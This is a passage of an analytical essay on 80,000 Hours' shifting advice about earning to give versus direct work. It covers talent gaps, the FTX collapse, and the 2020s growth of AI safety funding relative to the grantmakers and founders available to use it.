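The choice of respondents is a further weakness. They ran or worked for organisations that wanted recruits, and 80,000 Hours existed partly to supply those recruits. Answers to all three kinds of question suggested that people were scarcer than money, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the same group answered all three.

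80,000 Hours' other reply was that keeping a good employee is different from hiring one. Senior staff have to spend time searching, interviewing and training, and sometimes the hire does not work out. The organisations, most with fewer than 30 staff, could absorb only a few newcomers at a time. So a leader might refuse $1 million to lose a trusted colleague and still reasonably decide against another hiring round. This convincingly explains the slow hiring, but it also makes the survey much less useful for choosing a career, because most readers were potential applicants, not existing staff.

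In a podcast, *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), Todd illustrated the problem with an example from Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser, who had told 80,000 Hours in 2012 that funding was the main limit, had since run a recruitment round there. More than a hundred applicants had very strong CVs and seemed to share Open Philanthropy's aims. It gave 12 of them trials lasting several months and hired five, though it could afford more. Todd took this to mean that Open Philanthropy had plenty of able applicants but too few who could start useful research without much training. He admitted that he did not know its actual reasons for hiring only five.

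Some leaders doubted that higher pay would bring in many more hires. One guessed in 2017 that raising salaries by half would increase hiring by about a tenth. Another said of qualified people, "They just don't really exist." 80,000 Hours pointed out that an employer usually has to raise everyone's pay to be fair. If ten people get a 10% rise so that an eleventh will join, the eleventh effectively costs about two salaries, which is still a low price for somebody worth $1 million over three years.

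In the comments on his 2021 analysis, *Is effective altruism growing?*, Todd gave the example of ten staff who each earn $100,000 and produce $1 million of value a year. Doubling everyone's pay to attract one more person would raise costs by $1.2 million and value by only $1 million. If a 20% rise were enough, the organisation would come out nearly $700,000 ahead. Todd doubted that a 20% rise would attract one more person for every ten staff at 80,000 Hours, because he thought salary rarely decided whether a candidate joined. His case against higher pay depends on that impression, which several commenters did not share.

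### Particular skills and particular causes

By November 2018, 80,000 Hours thought that the phrase "talent gap" was confusing people and that this was partly its own fault. Problem areas, it now said, lack specific skills and not talent in general. For AI it named four kinds of people:

- machine learning researchers who understand AI safety, above all those able to do field-defining work
- operations staff able to run a small non-profit or academic institute
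- strategy and policy researchers who can make sense of a field with few settled questions
- people with the expertise and standing to work in influential government jobs, and a commitment to the issue.

This kind of talent gap is discouraging for most readers, since it exists because so few people fit the jobs. 80,000 Hours accepted that it "may be evidence that most people can't easily contribute". It also pointed out that organisations can be short of both skills and money, or of neither if they instead lack managers or good ideas. It still recommended direct work first for people with the right skills, and counted earning to give as a high-impact option for everyone else.

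The correction also gave a new definition, under which an organisation is talent-constrained if someone who could take a job there would typically contribute more by taking it than by earning to give. This definition matches the choice the person faces because it uses the amount they could donate, rather than their salary, which Todd's 2015 version used.

Kat Spartz had objected a few months earlier that even "the community" was too broad a unit. In *“EA” doesn’t have a talent gap. Different causes have different gaps* (Spartz, 2018), she estimated that work on global poverty needed about 10 more people and $86 million. Raising that money would take 1,720 donors, each giving half of a $100,000 salary. By her estimate, work on AI needed about 50 more people but very little more money, and some projects were turning large funders away. She was least sure of her estimate of 50 people. One commenter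 replied that if the whole AI safety community was only about that size, such a gap was huge. Another said that the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which worked partly on AI, was short of funds.

Spartz was right that needs differ by cause, and 80,000 Hours agreed. For AI risk, though, her breakdown leads to the advice 80,000 Hours was already giving.

### Todd counts the money and the people

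In July 2021 Todd tried to estimate how the balance between money and people had changed since 2015. *Is effective altruism growing?* reported that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruist causes, up from roughly $10 billion. He put the growth at 37% a year over five years, though over the six years to 2021 it is nearer 29%. The movement had about 7,400 active members, and that number had grown 10 to 20% a year between 2018 and 2020. Donors were spending only around $420 million a year, about 1% of what they had committed.

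Todd warned that the figures were very rough and that the total could easily be off by $10 billion. Moskovitz and Tuna held $22.5 billion of the $46 billion, and the founders of FTX held $16.5 billion. He wrote that the exchange could easily lose 80% of its value, and it collapsed late the next year. Not all of the money was available for AI safety either. A reply in the comments cited an estimate that Open Philanthropy would split its funds about equally between global health and longtermism, the view that puts great weight on the long-run future and that motivated much of its AI work.

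Todd illustrated the imbalance with what he called "semi-made-up numbers". He assumed that donors employ 30% of members at $100,000 each and can spend 2% of their capital every year without running it down. In 2015, donors with $10 billion could have spent $200 million, and employing 30% of 2,500 members would have cost $75 million, leaving $125 million. In 2021, donors with $50 billion could have spent $1 billion, and the same share of 7,500 members would have cost $225 million, leaving $775 million. The model exaggerates the surplus because it counts only members' salaries. Donors can also pay academics and others outside the movement, as Todd said.

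Todd most wanted researchers with ideas for large projects, founders and managers who could run them, and grantmakers who could judge them. He gave the example of someone who could lead an AI research lab. He thought a donor would typically have to give over $3 million a year, and often over $10 million, to be as valuable as one such person. For supporting staff, his range was $400,000 to $4 million. These figures are his own judgements, without even a small survey behind them, and they are far above the break-even figures from 2017. When a commenter asked whether people making more than $1 million should really leave for entry-level jobs, Todd said that those with little prospect of a big rise should seriously consider it.

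Such jobs were hard to get. Todd estimated that his top problem areas had about 240 openings a year for supporting staff, and that perhaps 1,000 members early in their careers wanted one.

He called FTX's success "arguably a huge vindication" of earning to give, but concluded that the extra money had made each additional donor less valuable, above all in longtermist causes. He advised people early in their careers to look hard at other options first, and those already earning to give to consider switching, especially if they had no chance of becoming extremely rich. He still thought medium-sized donors could be useful by backing small projects and individuals that Open Philanthropy could not easily fund, or by investing their money until funding was scarcer.

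Technology shares and cryptocurrencies then fell, and Todd revised his assessment in the summer of 2022. He explained his thinking in a July post on the EA Forum, *Let's stop saying 'funding overhang'* (Todd, 2022), and in August 80,000 Hours linked the analysis to a brief update. Todd wanted to drop "funding overhang", his own term for the surplus, because it made extra money sound useless. He preferred to talk about the bar, meaning how cost-effective a project must be to deserve funding. When donors have more money, they also fund weaker projects, so the bar falls and an extra dollar does less good.

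Vaidehi Agarwalla replied that 80,000 Hours had a habit of publishing a catchy idea and then telling people they had taken it too far. Her examples included earning to give, talent gaps and, most recently, the funding overhang. Todd partly agreed, and said that earning to give had been the earliest and most damaging case. He added that 80,000 Hours had not retracted the large majority of its key positions.

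He guessed that the bar for longtermist causes had been perhaps 10 units in 2015, had fallen to 2, and had then risen to 3. By those numbers, a dollar given to AI safety in mid-2022 did about 50% more good than at the low point, but less than a third as much as in 2015.

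## Late 2022 to 2026: after FTX, more money for AI safety and too few people to use it

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, four months after Todd's post about the funding bar, and billions of dollars of its customers' money went missing. More than a third of the money in his 2021 count had belonged to FTX's founders and was now gone. Nobody can say how much of it would have reached AI safety, because the founders intended to give most of it but had not budgeted it. But some projects already depended on grants from the FTX Foundation, the founders' charity. That November, Open Philanthropy publicly invited grantees who had lost this funding to apply to it instead.

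FTX's collapse did not bring back the shortage of 2012. Removing FTX's $16.5 billion from Todd's semi-made-up model for 2021 cuts the yearly surplus from $775 million to $445 million, still more than three times his figure for 2015. The model is too crude for the exact number to matter, but the surplus clearly did not depend on FTX alone.

The idea of earning to give probably suffered more. Sam Bankman-Fried founded FTX with the stated goal of earning to give, and 80,000 Hours had featured him on its page on the subject. He also donated to 80,000 Hours early in his career. A jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023, but 80,000 Hours still describes him on the page as charged rather than convicted. It writes that it felt "betrayed and shaken" and was ashamed of having promoted him.

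### What 80,000 Hours now says about earning to give

80,000 Hours revised its page on earning to give in 2023. It does not think earning to give is typically the best way to have an impact, but wants many people to consider it. The best candidates are people who could do very well in a high-earning job and have no equally good opportunity elsewhere. Earning to give also suits people who badly want to stay in a well-paid career, or who have looked for a suitable direct role and not found one. Everyone else can use it as a baseline, by estimating how much good they could do by donating and checking whether any other job would do more.

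The page's main example is Kaufman, the blogger who traced the history of the term. As a software engineer at Google, he could earn $250,000 and give away half, enough to pay nearly two heads of small charities at $65,000 each. 80,000 Hours cautions that this doesn't prove he did more good than he would have by running a charity, since there may have been no good charity heads who needed the money. Kaufman left Google in 2022 to work on detecting new pandemics in wastewater, and he now expects most of his impact to come from the work itself.

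To compare the two options, 80,000 Hours suggests asking the organisations one most admires. Someone who could donate $30,000 a year would ask whether they would rather have the money or have her join the staff and donate nothing. This is better than the surveys of 2017 and 2018 because the answer is about her, not a colleague the leader already trusts. It also takes her salary into account. If the job pays $80,000, an organisation that chooses the donation is $110,000 better off, so it has to judge whether it could do more with that money than with her. 80,000 Hours admits that not everyone can ask so directly. It is also hard to know at the start of a career how good one will become at either job, and a charity might be too polite to tell a potential donor that it would prefer the money.

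The advice on harmful jobs has changed the most. In 2013 MacAskill defended donating from some morally controversial careers. 80,000 Hours now tells readers not to take a job they think might be harmful in order to donate, even if they expect the donations to outweigh the harm. It says that anyone who thinks she is the exception is "almost certainly not". This rule deals with Drinkwater's hit man example more simply than the doctrine of double effect did. Its main purpose is to keep people from relying on their own estimates of the benefits, which may be biased because they want the salary.

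80,000 Hours is also unsure whether to encourage people to try to become extremely rich. Such people might donate hundreds of times more than others, but they are tempted to protect their fortunes unethically and have a lot of influence they could use badly. It recommends strong-willed advisers, formal corporate governance and a plan for handing over decisions about the money. It sees little of this danger in accounting, medicine or ordinary engineering. At the start, it had also worried that people would keep the money instead of donating it. It reports that many have stuck to their plans, but gives no numbers.

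These doubts are a problem for earning to give for AI risk. On the 2017 survey figures, a donor had to give at least $333,000 a year to match a senior hire. The jobs that pay enough for this, such as founding a technology company or quantitative trading, are mostly the ones where someone might become very rich.

### The turn to AI

In April 2025, 80,000 Hours announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that it would put nearly all its new effort into AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016 but had kept researching careers in many other areas. It changed course because it thought AGI might come soon and there was still time to influence the laws and norms around it. It kept its old articles online and called the decision a bet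 that might fail.

In January 2026, 80,000 Hours changed "AGI by 2030" in the announcement to "within the next decade", because it had come to think AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030. It gave neither period a probability above 50%. It remained focused on AI, and later in 2026 it stopped advertising mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change on its job board, in what a staff member called "an all-hands-on-deck situation".

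Shorter timelines weaken two of the old arguments for earning to give. MacAskill had valued money partly because a donor can change causes over thirty years, and Todd had expected donations to grow as young professionals were promoted. Both arguments apply much less to a graduate who plans to give most of her money in the 2040s if the important decisions come before 2035. Shorter timelines are less of a problem for someone who already has money, because she can donate it immediately, while changing career usually takes months.

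Earning to give has kept a small place in 80,000 Hours' advice on AI. Its 2022 profile of AI risk listed earning to give among "complementary roles". The 2026 version, *Loss of control*, does the same, alongside operations management and journalism, and puts technical research, strategy and policy first.

Some complementary roles are scarcer than others. In May 2026 Todd said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that many organisations surveyed by 80,000 Hours had named operations (management, accounting, hiring and finding offices) among their biggest talent bottlenecks. He also described communications and government policy as large gaps. 80,000 Hours had already listed operations staff in 2018 among the people AI safety lacked. In its newer career review on scaling organisations, it reports that many groups plan to grow fast on the new philanthropic money and struggle to fill senior management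 posts.

### Money waiting for grantmakers

*Grantmaking for AI safety*, a 2026 career review by 80,000 Hours, states most strongly that funding has grown faster than the supply of people to use it. Grantmakers find, judge and approve the projects that philanthropic funders pay for. Donors gave around $9 million to AI safety in 2017. In 2025, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, alone gave over $400 million, and it planned to spend over $1 billion in 2026.

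Much more money may follow. The review cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year once the two companies go public. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth, and the OpenAI Foundation controls hundreds of billions of dollars. The estimate covers all causes. If AI safety received 5% of it, the field would get $1.9 billion to $5 billion a year. 80,000 Hours' best guess is that philanthropic spending on the field up to mid-2026 was under $5 billion in total.

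Coefficient Giving has explained that much of the future funding it expects depends on "some extremely volatile assets" and may well never arrive. FTX's founders also looked very rich on paper before the company collapsed. But funding had already increased by 2026, and not all of the increase came from one fortune. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Coefficient Giving reported that it had directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, more than double the year before.

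According to the review, the funders now lack the staff to give the money away. It quotes Muehlhauser, now a managing director at Coefficient Giving, who says a new AI grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient Giving hires one fewer grantmaker, he says, those millions usually "just sit in an account for another year".

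Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' main funder and used to employ the review's author, as the review discloses. Its staff also supply most of the testimony. They are best placed to know whether they are short of colleagues, and 80,000 Hours heard the same from other large funders. Still, while Muehlhauser may well have been right both times, he reported a shortage of money in 2012, when the organisation he ran needed donations, and now reports a shortage of staff in 2026, when the one he helps run needs them.

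### How many donors is a grantmaker worth?

Suppose one person takes the grantmaking job and moves $30 million, while another earns to give and donates $100,000. The grantmaker moves 300 times as much, but the $30 million would exist even if she had not taken the job, and on Muehlhauser's account somebody would spend it about a year later. Her contribution is the benefit of spending it sooner, plus whatever she adds by choosing grants well.

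The value of a year's speed is uncertain. In the 2017 survey, the median organisation valued $100 now as much as $114 a year later. At that rate, moving the money one year earlier is worth

$30 million × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.14) ≈ $3.7 million

which makes her worth about 37 donors and not 300. That rate came from all kinds of effective altruist organisations at a time when few of them expected AGI within a decade. If a year's delay halved the value of AI safety grants, she would be worth 150 donors. She would be worth the full 300 only if the delay made the money useless.

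Delay matters for some grants. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient Giving describes two researchers who were leaving a major AI lab and had other job offers. A quick grant let them start a new organisation, and she thinks a slower one would probably have lost them. The delay may also last longer than a year. If funders have more money each year than their few grantmakers can handle, the unspent money adds to the next year's work, and the backlog clears only when they have hired enough grantmakers to catch up.

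Other considerations lower her number. Coefficient Giving may have had a second candidate almost as good, in which case replaceability applies to her as it did to Sophie. Junior grantmakers at other funders would probably move a few million dollars, not $30 million. 80,000 Hours also warns that even entry-level posts are hard to get, because funders are strict about whom they trust with millions of dollars. An applicant with a one-in-twenty chance should consider the donations she would make if she failed.

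The donor's $100,000 needs a discount as well. If she gives it to a large fund that already has more than it can spend, it sits unspent and achieves nothing this year. To do better, she has to find a good project herself, which makes her a part-time grantmaker. 80,000 Hours suggests this as practice for grantmaking jobs and points readers to Michael Dickens, who writes up his personal donations in great detail.

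Even after these corrections, a competent grantmaker at a large funder probably does more than someone who gives $100,000 a year. "Dozens of donors" is easier to defend than "hundreds", and it applies to the few dozen people the field needs, according to the review.

### Money waiting for founders

More grantmakers would not help much if there were nobody good to fund. Later in 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Max Nadeau on recruiting founders for a new wave of AI safety nonprofits* described a shortage of people to fund. Nadeau works on technical AI safety at Coefficient Giving, which has listed dozens of organisations it would like somebody to start. 80,000 Hours introduced the interview by saying that millions were available and the hard part was "finding people to take the money".

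Coefficient Giving's programme for them, Project Tailwind, offers:

- $200,000 to $2 million to start, without any preliminary results
- $2 million to $20 million for teams with early results
- much more in exceptional cases, even for new organisations.

Resolution, a research centre started by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, received $160 million. That grant is more than five times the $30 million a new grantmaker might move in a year, so a funder with too few staff can still spend quickly if it trusts someone enough, but such people are hard to find. A founder needs to explain convincingly how the work will reduce catastrophic risks, including who will use the research and what they will do differently because of it. The field may have plenty of people who would like $2 million and still be short of founders who can do this, just as Open Philanthropy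 once had a hundred strong applicants and hired five.

80,000 Hours' *Luke Muehlhauser on the most important AI safety work nobody is doing* made the same case for AI governance in autumn 2026. Muehlhauser wants new organisations to test AI models independently, investigate accidents and check companies' safety claims. Many of these projects could attract large grants, but few people are willing to build them.

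### Todd's case for donating anyway

Todd still thinks donors can help. In May 2026 he told 80,000 Hours that he disagreed with the idea that "money can't really do anything within AI". He had noticed that many people who consider AI the most pressing problem give to the Against Malaria Foundation. He said the returns to money and to work can differ between fields, but the difference has to be extreme before it makes sense to work on one cause and donate to another. Qureshi, who hosted the interview, put donating first in her written list of his suggestions for helping without changing career.

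His example was METR, an organisation that measures how close AI is to automating AI research. METR had told him that it had about 30 excellent projects but only enough staff to do one or two in the next quarter. Extra money would let it buy more computing power for its experiments and hire better engineers, who could earn huge salaries at AI companies. He did not think METR was the best place to donate, but he thought it showed that good places exist.

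It is an odd proof, because METR's stated problem was a lack of staff. In *Your Biggest Lever*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast released the same month, Todd used METR to show why technical people should work in AI safety. The figures given there were 20 projects and capacity for two or three. A donation helps METR with staffing only if higher pay attracts better engineers, and in 2021 Todd had doubted that salary often decided whether a candidate joined 80,000 Hours. He may be right about METR now, since AI companies pay far more than they did. The case for donating towards computing power is simpler, because anyone with money can buy it.

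Todd also has to explain why a large funder would not pay for all this first. On The Cognitive Revolution, he acknowledged that a really good organisation can raise a lot of money quickly and that several new funders had appeared, but said more money still helps because there is always more to do. That is true, but it doesn't tell small donors where their money would make a difference. A better answer is that large funders leave gaps. Good Ventures has stopped funding some areas that Coefficient Giving used to support, and busy grantmakers miss projects that a well-informed donor might notice.

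That month he also gave a stricter test on EconTalk, an economics podcast, where he advised donors to look for good organisations with "lots of people who want to work for them" but no money to pay them. If Nadeau and Muehlhauser are right, large parts of AI safety fail that test. His example of earning to give on the podcast was Fred Mulder, who thought he would make a terrible social worker, so he became a dealer in Picasso prints and gave to charity instead.

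Todd told 80,000 Hours that changing career would have "an even bigger impact" than donating.

### Working for an AI company in order to donate

AI companies now pay some of the highest salaries that people who worry about AI can earn, so they are an obvious place to earn to give. 80,000 Hours' recent advice on these jobs is mostly about the work itself. Its 2025 announcement said that employees of AI companies can accidentally do a lot of harm. Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that these companies are among the best places for technical safety research, but that their staff may also speed up dangerous technology. He found it suspiciously convenient when someone concludes that the most impactful job is at a famous, fast-growing, highly paid company. He recommended having a concrete strategy, writing down in advance what would make one reconsider, and keeping friends who will object.

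Wiblin went further on 80,000 Hours' podcast in autumn 2026, urging all staff at AI companies to reassess whether their current role was their best opportunity. He argued that helping to make AI more capable looked worse than before, especially if it sped up the arrival of AI systems that improve themselves, and that purely commercial work needed less and less help.

80,000 Hours' rule on harmful jobs also covers someone who takes such a job for the salary and gives the money away, though neither Todd nor Wiblin was discussing that case. Under this rule, she should not take the job to fund her donations if she thinks her work would make a catastrophe more likely, but if she thinks it is neutral or useful, she can earn to give there as she could anywhere else. People who worry about AI disagree sharply about whether such work makes a catastrophe more likely, and Todd attributed much of the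 disagreement to how likely they think catastrophe is.

Much of the money that 80,000 Hours expects to reach AI safety over the next few years would come from people who became rich by building advanced AI, but under the rule, some of its readers would have had to turn those jobs down.
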